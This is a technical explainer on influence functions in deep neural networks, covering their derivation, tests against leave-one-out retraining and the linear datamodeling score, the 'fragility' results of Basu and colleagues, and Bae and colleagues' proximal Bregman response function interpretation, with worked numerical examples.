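# How reliable influence functions are in deep neural networks

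## What influence functions estimate and how the estimates are tested

An influence function is a technique from robust statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples had slightly more or less weight. In machine learning, it is mainly used to approximate, without retraining, how the model would differ if that example had never been in the training set. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s for small regression problems, in which a single odd measurement could distort the whole fit. A 1980 paper by Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg dealt with 24 data points and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the technique to modern machine learning, and researchers have since used it to trace predictions back to training data, find mislabelled examples and craft poisoned ones.

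Influence function estimates agree well with actual retraining in linear models but often do not in deep neural networks, and researchers disagree about why. Some hold that the estimator fails. Others blame the retraining test, which may be too noisy to judge the estimates by. A third group thinks the estimates are accurate, but for a different quantity from the one people usually compare them with. Much of this disagreement is about how the formula is derived and what people check it against.

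### Loss, gradient and Hessian

Write θ for the parameters of a model, which in a neural network are its weights. The loss L(z, θ) is a number that measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on an example z. For a classifier, it is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over the N training examples small:

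J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

The gradient of this function, ∇J(θ), lists one slope per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training algorithms repeatedly take small steps against the gradient, and every slope is zero at a minimum of the loss.

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measure how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves. With one parameter, it is a single number, the curvature, which is large for a narrow valley and small for a wide one. With many parameters, its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. If they are all positive, the matrix is "positive definite" and the loss surface is locally shaped like a bowl. The surface is flat along a direction with a zero eigenvalue and bends downwards along one with a negative eigenvalue.

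### Deriving the estimate

Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise J. Now give one training example z an extra weight ε and minimise again:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0, θ(ε) is θ̂. At ε = −1/N, the extra term cancels z's term in the average, so θ(−1/N) is the model that training would produce without z. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) calls this map from weight to parameters the response function. Computing it exactly would require retraining, so influence functions approximate it with its tangent at ε = 0.

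To find the tangent, note that θ(ε) is a minimum for every small ε, so the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero there:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate both sides with respect to ε. The first term gives the Hessian of J times dθ/dε. The product rule splits the second into ∇L(z, θ(ε)) and a remainder multiplied by ε, which vanishes at ε = 0. What remains is

H dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

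Moving along the tangent by ε = −1/N gives the estimated parameters after removal:

θ(−1/N) ≈ θ̂ + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Usually people care less about the parameters than about some prediction. For a test example t, the chain rule multiplies the change in parameters by the slope of the test loss:

change in L(t) after removing z ≈ (1/N) ∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive value means removing z raises the test loss, so z was helpful. Papers use different sign conventions. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, score the effect of giving z more weight, so a positive score marks a harmful example.

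The formula measures more than the similarity between two examples. The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) is large for training examples that the model fits badly, so outliers count for more. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters, which move further in directions that hardly affect the loss on other examples. Koh and Liang checked that both parts matter with a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, the formula rated every training image with the test image's label as helpful and every other image as harmful, even though many of the harmful images shared the test image's label.

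The inverse Hessian is the hardest part to compute. For a model with p parameters and N training examples, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of Np² + p³ operations, which is infeasible for a large network. Koh and Liang approximated the inverse-Hessian-vector product, H⁻¹∇L(t, θ̂), without forming the matrix. They used an iterative solver that needs only products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. After doing this once for a test example, they could score each training example with a single dot product.

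The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. It also assumes that this minimum is unique, so that θ(ε) refers to a single model, and that the Hessian there is positive definite, which means the loss curves upward in every direction and the Hessian can be inverted. Koh and Liang assumed a twice-differentiable, strictly convex training loss, which gives a unique minimum, and also assumed a positive-definite Hessian. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions on the loss. Neural networks generally don't, because they can have many minima, engineers often stop training early, and the Hessian at the stopping point may have zero or negative eigenvalues. Practitioners handle these eigenvalues by adding a small positive constant to the Hessian's diagonal (damping), often after replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton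 Hessian, an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues.

### A model with one parameter

A simple model that meets all the conditions is a single number θ fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with squared loss, L(z, θ) = (θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 4. The second derivative of the average loss is 2, so H = 2.

Removing the 10 leaves 1, 2 and 3, whose mean is 2. For the influence estimate, the gradient of the loss on 10 at θ = 4 is 2(4 − 10) = −12. Dividing by the Hessian gives −6, and multiplying by 1/N = 1/4 gives an estimated change of −1.5, so the estimated new mean is 2.5.

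The assumptions hold here. The estimate is off because the true response is a curve, θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), and the estimate follows its tangent at ε = 0, 4 + 6ε, all the way to ε = −1/4. That step removes a quarter of the data, which is too large a change for the tangent to stay close to the curve. For this model, the estimated shift is always (N − 1)/N of the true one, which is three quarters with four data points and 99.998% with 55,000.

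Estimating the effect on a test example's loss adds another approximation, because the chain rule also treats that loss as linear. For example, if the test example is the number 5, the model's loss on it is (4 − 5)² = 1.

| Removed | True new mean | Estimated new mean | True change in test loss | Estimated change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.75 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 4.50 | −0.89 | −1.00 |
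| 3 | 4.33 | 4.25 | −0.56 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.50 | +8.00 | +3.00 |

The estimates all have the correct sign and rank the four removals in the correct order, but the estimate of the largest effect is off by more than half.

### Testing estimates against retraining

Leave-one-out retraining tests an influence estimate by deleting the example, training the model again and measuring what changed. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), it is the oldest measure of influence, which Cook and Weisberg called case deletion diagnostics. Doing this for every example in a training set of size n requires training n + 1 models, so in practice researchers pick a test example, compute influence estimates for the training set, and retrain for only a few dozen or a few hundred removals. They then report the correlation between the estimates and the measured changes.

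Two correlation coefficients are commonly used. Pearson's is 1 when the points of a scatter plot lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman's applies the same calculation to ranks, so it is 1 whenever the estimates put the removals in the right order. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) report both in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* and think Spearman's is often better, because people who use influence to explain a prediction mostly want the important examples in the right order.

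Neither coefficient measures whether the estimated effects are the right size. In the table above, the Spearman correlation between true and estimated changes in test loss is 1 and the Pearson correlation is about 0.99, despite the error on the largest change. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) plots estimated against measured loss changes for a very small network trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and a somewhat larger one trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The estimates followed the measurements closely for the Iris network and were far from them for the MNIST network, but the absolute Spearman correlation was 0.85 for both. A high coefficient is therefore weaker evidence of accurate estimates than it seems, at least without a scatter plot.

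The result also depends on which examples are removed. Most tests retrain only for the examples with the largest estimated influence, 40 of them in many of Basu and colleagues' experiments. This is a sensible way to save compute, since the effects of the other examples may be too small to measure, but the coefficient then describes only the top-ranked examples and not the whole training set.

Retraining without the example can start from the original random initialisation (a cold start) or from the parameters already trained (a warm start). A warm start takes much less compute because a short run is enough. When the training loss is strongly convex, the choice makes no difference because both runs end at the same minimum, but in a neural network they can reach different parameters. Bae and colleagues point out that the influence formula corresponds more naturally to the warm start because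 it is a local approximation around the trained parameters. Basu and colleagues used warm starts for most of their tests, and when they compared the two procedures they found only small differences in the resulting parameters and similar correlations.

The number of training runs needed to test influence estimates grows quickly. For example, *LoRIF* (2026) tested estimates on GPT2-small, a small language model, with 1,024 training sequences. The experiment covered 50 removals of one sequence each. It repeated everything with 50 random seeds, which control such things as the starting weights and the order of the data, to average out the randomness of training. This took 2,550 training runs.

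### The linear datamodeling score

This expense is one reason why most current work uses a different test, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. Instead of removing one example at a time, it removes many at once and asks whether the estimates can predict the outcome. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training set, each containing the same fraction of the data.
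2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a test example, such as the loss.
3. For each subset, add up the scores that the method gave to the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the m predictions and the m recorded outputs.

Averaging this correlation over many test examples gives the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. A score of 1 means the method ranks all the subsets correctly. Influence estimates can be scored this way without adjustment because they are first-order approximations, so the estimated effect of a group is the sum of the estimated effects of its members.

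Park and colleagues estimate that computing the LDS requires training 100 to 500 models. That is still a lot, but the same models can be used for every test example and every method being compared. The current definition, given in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026), uses the expected output of a model retrained on each subset, so evaluators usually train several models per subset with different seeds and average their outputs. Vary and colleagues describe the LDS as a standard metric for the field, but they also found that the usual formula is biased when the number of subsets is small. On an image classifier, a corrected formula needed 32 subsets to match the accuracy of the usual one with 96.

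The LDS and leave-one-out retraining can disagree about the same method. Each LDS prediction sums many scores, so errors on individual examples can partly cancel, and a good LDS does not show that any single estimate is right. Adding scores also limits what the predictions can capture. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a small counterexample with four groups of training data arranged in two pairs, where training succeeds only if the subset includes at least one group from each pair. Dividing the credit evenly gives each group a score of 1/4, so the scores sum to 1/2 for all six ways of choosing two groups, even though four of those choices succeed and two fail.

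### The first tests on machine-learning models

Before the LDS existed, Koh and Liang tested their influence estimates by leave-one-out retraining. They started with a case that satisfies the assumptions, a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters and a penalty on large weights, trained on 55,000 MNIST digits. They chose a misclassified test image, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss "matched closely", in their words, and fell close to the diagonal of a scatter plot. The stochastic solver, which needs less computation, also did well, although it sampled fewer images than the training set contained.

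Later work supports this result, and there is little dispute about it for regularised linear models. Bae and colleagues trained regularised logistic regression on two small medical datasets, separately measured each source of disagreement between influence estimates and retraining, and found all of them to be small.

Koh and Liang also tested influence functions on a linear support vector machine, whose loss has a kink where the second derivative does not exist. Setting the derivative to zero at the kink made the estimates far too large. They then kept the trained weights but computed influence with a smoothed version of the loss. These estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining on the original loss, and 0.91 with much coarser smoothing. So the estimates could be accurate even when an assumption was violated, provided that the approximation kept the relevant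 information about curvature.

The test that mattered most for deep learning used a convolutional neural network, then the standard type for images, with 2,616 parameters. Koh and Liang used such a small network, and only a tenth of the MNIST training set, because they had to retrain it repeatedly. The network had not converged after 500,000 training steps, and its training loss fell from 0.14 to 0.12 over the next 500,000. The Hessian was also not positive definite, so they added a damping constant of 0.01. For each of the 100 most influential training images, they removed that image and retrained the network for 30,000 steps, starting from the trained parameters. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.86.

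This result was encouraging because the estimates agreed fairly well with retraining even though the network broke several conditions of the derivation. Koh and Liang also gave an argument for why they might agree. When the parameters are near a minimum but not at it, a step towards the minimum after reweighting z has two parts. One comes from the gradient left over from unfinished training and is the same for every z, and the other is the influence of z. Comparisons between training examples should therefore hold even if the absolute numbers shift. Since the method worked fairly well on an unconverged network with a badly behaved Hessian, there seemed to be no obvious reason why it should fail on a larger one.

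This was thin evidence for such a broad hope, because it came from one very small network, covered only the examples at the top of the influence ranking, and used a reference that itself started from the trained parameters. Basu and colleagues remark that people sometimes believe influence functions will work for deep networks despite the non-convex loss. They knew of only a few successful demonstrations on a deep network, including this one, and their own results on larger networks were much worse.

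## The view that influence estimates fail in deep networks

The one encouraging result on a deep network was Koh and Liang's test on a small convolutional network. In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021, Basu and colleagues asked which other deep networks influence estimation works for, and their answer was pessimistic. They call influence estimates "fragile" because agreement with retraining was good in some settings and poor in others, depending on the network's depth and width, the test example, and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training.

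Their experiments range from tiny networks trained on the Iris flower dataset to a network trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. On Iris, agreement was worse in larger networks and in those trained without weight decay. No correlation reached 0.15 on ImageNet. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers between these two extremes.

### The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and is harder to classify than the MNIST digits. Basu and colleagues compared six networks: Koh and Liang's convolutional network, with about 2,600 parameters; LeNet, with 44,000; and the much larger VGG13, VGG14, ResNet18 and ResNet50, whose names give their number of layers. They did not test the smallest network on CIFAR-10 because it was too inaccurate there.

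For each trained network, they picked the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. For each test image, they estimated the influence of the training images and took the 40 training images with the highest scores. They removed these one at a time, each time continuing from the trained parameters for 6% of the original number of training steps. These networks all used a weight decay of 0.001. They repeated the test for the highest-loss image on networks without weight decay. Each entry below is the Pearson correlation between the estimated and measured changes in loss over 40 removals, for a single test image.

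| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.41 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
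| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

On MNIST, the Pearson correlation for the highest-loss image falls from 0.95 in the small network to 0.24 in ResNet50. Only the small network's estimates were good for both that image and the median one, as LeNet's were good for the first but poor for the second. Basu and colleagues describe the decline with depth as consistent, which is true of the Spearman correlations for the highest-loss image (0.87, 0.51, 0.44, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22 down the table). The Pearson correlations are less orderly, since ResNet18's is higher than those of both VGG networks. Spearman's coefficient is lower than Pearson's in 28 of the 33 comparisons.

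On CIFAR-10, by contrast, four of the five networks trained with weight decay had correlations above 0.6 for the highest-loss image, and the fifth, ResNet50, had 0.46. Basu and colleagues suggest that this is because networks of similar depth are less over-parameterised on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. They describe the drop in correlation from the highest-loss image to the median one as marginal for most networks. The drop was marginal for VGG13, but the correlation for ResNet18 fell from 0.64 to 0.25.

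The results on weight decay are mixed. Basu and colleagues conclude that it is important for good estimates in certain architectures and datasets, and the results for the two smallest networks support this. Without weight decay, the small network's correlation on MNIST dropped from 0.95 to 0.41, and LeNet's fell below 0.2 on both datasets. But on CIFAR-10, three of the five networks did better without it. VGG13 reached 0.79 without weight decay and 0.67 with it, and VGG14 and ResNet18 also improved. Basu and colleagues note that the correlations without weight decay are high on CIFAR-10 but do not explain why. Their conclusion allows for such exceptions because it is limited to "certain" architectures and datasets, but for the same reason it gives little guidance about a new network.

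### Dependence on the test image and the training images

In a second experiment, Basu and colleagues studied the small network more closely, in nearly the same set-up as Koh and Liang. They took several test images with high loss instead of one. For each test image, they retrained the network with one training image left out at a time, first for the 100 images with the highest influence scores and then for 100 images around the 30th percentile.

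For the top 100, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, even though the network, its training and the estimation method stayed the same. Koh and Liang reported their correlation of 0.86 for a single test image.

For the training images around the 30th percentile, agreement was much worse. An appendix repeats the comparison with different numbers of training images and several random initialisations, and again the estimates were good for the most influential images and poor for the least influential. Basu and colleagues conclude that only the estimates for the top training images are precise, but the experiment does not quite establish this. Removing an image of low influence changes the test loss very little, so small irregularities in the retraining runs could be larger than that change, and then even perfect estimates would correlate poorly with the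 measurements.

They also varied the strength of weight decay. Without any, the estimates were poor for every test image, and beyond 0.01 the agreement started to fall again. In an appendix on deeper networks, however, an increase from 0.03 to 0.075 raised the Spearman correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. Both results can be right if the best setting differs between networks, which they suggest as one reason why their results vary so much between architectures. If so, the single value of 0.001 in the main comparison may have suited some networks better than others.

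Other choices mattered less, at least in small networks. For the small network and LeNet trained on MNIST, the correlations varied little across initialisations. Training LeNet with four different optimisers gave a Pearson correlation of 0.72 ± 0.04 and a Spearman correlation of 0.56 ± 0.11.

The poorest results on small images came from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Basu and colleagues trained ResNet18 on it from several initialisations and tested three images with the highest losses and two near the median. The influence estimates agreed poorly with the results of retraining. They also tested eight images at once, two from each of four levels of loss, which is the paper's best answer to the worry about relying on single images. In this test, the Pearson and Spearman correlations were 0.91 and 0.78 for the small network on a tenth of MNIST, and 0.15 and 0.11 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100.

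The training images with the highest estimated influence also vary in how sensible they look. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of an aeroplane, the top five images for ResNet18 were all aeroplanes, but for a photograph of a bird, two of the five came from other classes. Basu and colleagues warn against judging the estimates this way, since an explanation can look convincing without matching what the model would have done if the data had been different.

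### The curvature explanation

Basu and colleagues list four possible causes of poor estimates:

- The loss of a deep network is not convex, so a retrained model that starts elsewhere can end at very different parameters with about the same loss.
- The eigenvalues of the Hessian may be very large in very deep networks, which would make the first-order approximation inaccurate.
- Large networks need an approximate solver for the inverse-Hessian-vector product, and the solver may be wrong.
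- Architectures differ in the shape of the loss surface around the trained parameters.

They attribute the effect of depth partly to the second cause. An influence estimate is a linear approximation to the response function, so it omits every higher-order term. They argue that when the loss surface curves sharply around the trained parameters, these terms are large and the estimate differs greatly from the result of retraining.

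The evidence in "Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" comes mainly from Iris networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. As depth increased, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue rose, and the sizes of the parameter changes from the formula agreed less well with those from retraining. The appendix experiment on weight decay in deeper networks is consistent with this, because stronger weight decay both improved the correlation and reduced the curvature. The paper says only that curvature "possibly" sets an upper bound on the error.

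A large eigenvalue does not make the approximation worse by itself. If every loss is multiplied by 100 in the model that fits a mean to 1, 2, 3 and 10, the second derivative rises from 2 to 200 and the gradient for the data point 10 goes from −12 to −1,200. Their ratio is still −6, so the estimated mean after removing the 10 is still 2.5. The parameter estimate goes wrong when the removed example supplies a large part of the curvature, as the 10 does here, or when the curvature changes between the old parameters and the new ones. The largest eigenvalue measures neither of these. The inverse Hessian also makes the parameters move least in the directions where curvature is largest.

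The largest eigenvalue could therefore rise alongside the error without causing it, and Epifano and colleagues have evidence for this. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times at each network size and also found that the eigenvalue rose with depth and width, but the correlation between estimates and retraining did not fall significantly. They point out that Basu and colleagues report no statistical tests. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they agree with Basu and colleagues that the correlation falls sharply beyond a small network, but disagree about the cause, which they suspect is the way people test the estimates.

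The more general claim, that a first-order approximation degrades with distance, is better supported. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested it on logistic regression for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. This model has a single optimum, so they could compute the true response to a finite change in an example's weight. The estimated ranking of the training examples became less accurate as the change grew. In a related test, they moved the parameters by one gradient step of varying size. The ranking worsened with step size when they measured the effect on the loss, which is curved, but stayed accurate when they measured the effect on the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability), which is linear in the parameters.

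It is less clear that this mechanism explains the results on deep networks. Removing one of MNIST's 60,000 training images is a very small change, and a tangent should stay close to the curve over such a short step unless the curve bends abruptly. Later work has still built on the idea. According to *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025), influence estimates are inaccurate because they lack a correction for local sharpness, however efficiently they are computed.

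*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) calls it a common misconception that influence functions apply only to convex losses. The derivation needs only a strict local minimum, where the loss rises in every direction nearby, and the estimate then predicts how that particular minimum moves. Deep networks often don't meet even this weaker condition.

### How far the results generalise

The main comparison uses one test image for each entry, which is risky. In the second experiment, changing the test image for the small network moved the Spearman correlation by as much as 0.54. Among the networks trained with weight decay, no two neighbours in the main comparison differ by that much on the highest-loss image, so a different image could easily reorder VGG13, VGG14 and the ResNets.

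Forty removals also leave considerable statistical uncertainty. Under the usual approximation, which treats the 40 pairs as independent and roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.24 has a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.51. The interval for VGG13 on CIFAR-10 is 0.45 to 0.81 with weight decay and 0.63 to 0.88 without it. These intervals overlap, so the comparison is weak evidence that weight decay lowers the correlation. LeNet's drop from 0.81 to 0.19 without weight decay is too large to be explained by the sample of removals.

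The contrast between very small and large networks on MNIST is better supported. None of the twelve correlations for the four largest networks was above 0.49, whereas the small network with weight decay had correlations above 0.9 for both images. The check with eight test images also found a large gap, but it changed the dataset as well as the network.

The results on CIFAR-10 do not show that influence estimates fail in deep networks generally. VGG13, a far larger network than the one Koh and Liang used successfully, had correlations of 0.67 and 0.66 on its two test images. The same estimator on the same architecture reached only 0.34 and 0.29 on MNIST. "Fragile" is a fair description, because results on one dataset would not have predicted results on the other. A low correlation could also come from either the estimate or the retraining. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found the retraining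 results themselves too variable to trust.

### How later work uses the verdict

Later papers often repeat the conclusion without these details. In *IMU*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025) report as a finding that influence estimates are "often brittle and unreliable". Their paper is about machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget selected data. They mention that other researchers have defended influence functions in deep networks, but they compute influence only for the last layer and treat the earlier layers as fixed. This makes the problem convex and greatly reduces computation.

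*Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) cites Basu and colleagues for the "great challenges" of applying influence functions to deep models. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also calls computing them "unreliable in practice" for deep networks, although the reasons it lists come from Bae and colleagues. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) describes the problem as fragility and emphasises sensitivity to hyperparameters and Hessian approximations.

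The strongest version of this view is in *if influence functions are not approximating leave one out*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. According to the post, Basu and colleagues showed that influence functions are a "terrible approximation" of leave-one-out retraining in neural networks. The reported correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.95, which doesn't support so strong a claim. The post illustrates the claim with a figure from Bae and colleagues, who used it in arguing that the estimates are accurate for a different quantity.

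In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) discuss the finding that influence estimates fail in deep networks along with replies to it, including Epifano and colleagues' objection to the test procedure and evidence that randomness in training accounts for much of the mismatch between the estimates and retraining. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), who study language models, doubt the estimates on theoretical grounds, because neural networks usually violate the assumptions of the derivation and the standard fixes change what the estimate measures.

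## The view that influence estimates answer a different question

In 2022, Bae and colleagues introduced the idea that the standard fixes change what an influence estimate measures, and used it to defend the method. They accept that influence estimates agree poorly with leave-one-out retraining in neural networks, but they attribute most of the disagreement to the formula describing a different change to the trained model than the one retraining produces. They defined the change that the formula describes and called it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. In their experiments, influence estimates were close to the PBRF, even in networks where the same estimates had almost no correlation with retraining.

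### Five sources of mismatch

Bae and colleagues looked for the sources of the disagreement by going from cold-start retraining to the influence estimate in five steps. Each step changes one thing, and the distance between the models before and after that change measures one source of mismatch. In the table, z is the removed example.

| Model | What training minimises | Starting point | Name of the difference from the row above |
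|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Training loss without z | Original initialisation | – |
| Warm start | Training loss without z | Trained parameters | Warm-start gap |
| Proximal warm start | Training loss without z, plus a penalty on moving the parameters | Trained parameters | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | Change in predictions, minus the loss on z, plus the same penalty | Trained parameters | Non-convergence gap |
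| Linearised PBRF | The same, with local approximations of the network and the loss | Trained parameters | Linearization error |
| Influence estimate | Nothing (an iterative solver applies the formula) | Trained parameters | Solver error |

The warm-start gap exists because a neural network's loss can have many minima, and the starting point affects which one training reaches. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and two training examples. It fits the first example when a = 1 and the second when b = 1. Gradient descent from a = b = 0 ends at a = b = 1. If we delete the second example and retrain, nothing changes b. A cold start from a = b = 0 therefore ends at a = 1 and b = 0, while a warm start from the trained parameters stays at a = b = 1. Both models fit the remaining example perfectly.

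The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding λ to the diagonal of the Hessian is equivalent to penalising the training loss by λ/2 times the squared distance from the trained parameters, so the damped estimate describes a warm start that is kept close to those parameters. Bae and colleagues point out that stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect when the loss is quadratic, so the penalised run is a little like a warm start that takes only a few steps.

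The non-convergence gap arises because engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Further training therefore changes the model even if no data is removed. Bae and colleagues illustrate this with a partly trained classifier of points in a plane. When they removed one point and retrained, the boundary between the classes moved everywhere, to fit the other points better. The influence estimate predicted a change only near the removed point.

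The last two sources are more familiar approximation errors. Linearization error comes from using a linear approximation to a curved function, and it grows with the amount of data removed. Solver error comes from stopping the iterative method for the inverse-Hessian-vector product, usually LiSSA, before it has fully converged.

Bae and colleagues call the first three differences "gaps" and the other two "errors". An error means that the calculation missed its target, and more computation or a smaller removal would reduce it. With a gap, both results can be correct. In the model with parameters a and b, the cold start gives b = 0, which is the value the model would have had if it had never been trained on the second example. The warm start gives b = 1, which is the value the existing model has after it continues training without that example.

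This view is more convincing for some gaps than for others. It is most convincing for non-convergence, because someone who wants to know what one example did doesn't want the effect of longer training mixed in. Here Bae and colleagues go further and say that influence estimates are arguably more useful than retraining. The warm-start gap is harder to dismiss, because many people who ask about influence do want to know about the model that would have existed without the example. The proximity gap corresponds to the least natural question of the three, because the penalty is there to make a matrix invertible.

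### The PBRF term by term

Write θˢ for the trained parameters, converged or not, and f(θ, x) for the network's output on an input x. With the same sign convention as in the classical derivation, where ε = −1/N removes z, the PBRF is

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The sum runs over the whole training set and takes the place of the training loss. Each Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance between the new output y and the old output yˢ:

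Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = ℓ(y, tᵢ) − ℓ(yˢ, tᵢ) − ∇ℓ(yˢ, tᵢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

Here ℓ is the loss as a function of the output and tᵢ is the correct answer. The divergence is the height of the loss curve at y above its tangent at yˢ. A convex curve never drops below its tangents, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the output has not changed. Bae and colleagues therefore assume that the loss is convex in the network's outputs. The usual losses satisfy this assumption, which is much weaker than convexity in the parameters.

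For squared loss, the divergence simplifies to (y − yˢ)². For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities. The correct answer tᵢ cancels out in both cases, so the sum penalises every change in the model's predictions on the training set, even one that makes them more accurate. Bae and colleagues describe minimising the sum as training on a dataset whose labels are the model's own predictions. Since the model already fits those labels perfectly, θˢ is a minimum of the sum no matter how early training stopped.

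Only the term ε L(z, θ) pulls the parameters away from θˢ. At ε = −1/N, it subtracts z's share of the training loss, so the minimiser has a higher loss on z than the trained model. The final term keeps the parameters themselves close to θˢ, and its λ is the damping constant.

The PBRF is the model we get by pushing the trained network away from fitting z while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

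### Why the influence estimate is its first derivative

The link to the influence formula depends on the curvature of this objective at θˢ. By the chain rule, the gradient of one divergence with respect to the parameters is

Jᵢᵀ (∇ℓ(y, tᵢ) − ∇ℓ(yˢ, tᵢ))

where Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. Differentiating again with the product rule gives two parts. One is JᵢᵀHᵢJᵢ, where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The other multiplies the second derivatives of the network by the difference in brackets. At θˢ the new output equals the old one, so the difference is zero and this part vanishes. Averaging over the training set leaves

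G = (1/N) Σ JᵢᵀHᵢJᵢ

which is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The penalty on the parameters adds λ to each diagonal entry, and the term in ε adds nothing at ε = 0. The curvature of the whole objective at θˢ is therefore G + λI, where I is the identity matrix.

The ordinary training loss has only ∇ℓ(yˢ, tᵢ) where the PBRF has a difference of two gradients, so this term vanishes only if the model fits the example perfectly. It is also the term that can give the Hessian negative eigenvalues.

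The rest follows the classical derivation. The gradient of the objective is zero at θ(ε) for every small ε, and differentiating that condition gives

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

This is exactly the damped Gauss-Newton influence estimate that practitioners were already computing. The derivation requires only a smooth network, a loss that is convex in the outputs and a positive λ. Training doesn't have to have converged, and the network's loss surface can have any number of minima.

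Bae and colleagues differentiated the PBRF directly only for models that are linear in their parameters. For other networks, they replaced the outputs and the loss with local approximations and showed that the damped estimate solves the simplified problem. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) give the curvature of the PBRF objective directly as the damped Gauss-Newton matrix.

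Later papers differ in whether they present the damped formula as exact. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) calls it the exact influence for the PBRF, while *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) presents it as an approximation. Both are correct, because the formula is exact for an infinitesimal change in z's weight and approximate for removing z.

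### The example of the mean

In the earlier example, a single number θ is fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 10 with squared loss, and its best value is 4. Suppose training stopped early, at θˢ = 3, and we remove the 1.

Retraining until convergence gives the mean of 2, 3 and 10, which is 5. This is two units above the trained model's θ of 3, but one of those units has nothing to do with the removal, since more training on all four numbers would have moved θ from 3 to 4.

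Without damping, the PBRF minimises (θ − 3)² − ¼(θ − 1)². Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(θ − 3) = ½(θ − 1), so θ is about 3.67. The influence estimate uses the gradient of the loss on the number 1 at θ = 3, which is 2(3 − 1) = 4, and the curvature, which is 2. The estimated change is therefore 4/2 × 1/4 = 0.5, which gives θ = 3.5.

| Training stopped at | Damping constant | Retraining without the 1 | PBRF | Influence estimate |
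|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 3.67 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.29 | 3.25 |
| 4 (converged) | 0 | 5 | 5.00 | 4.75 |

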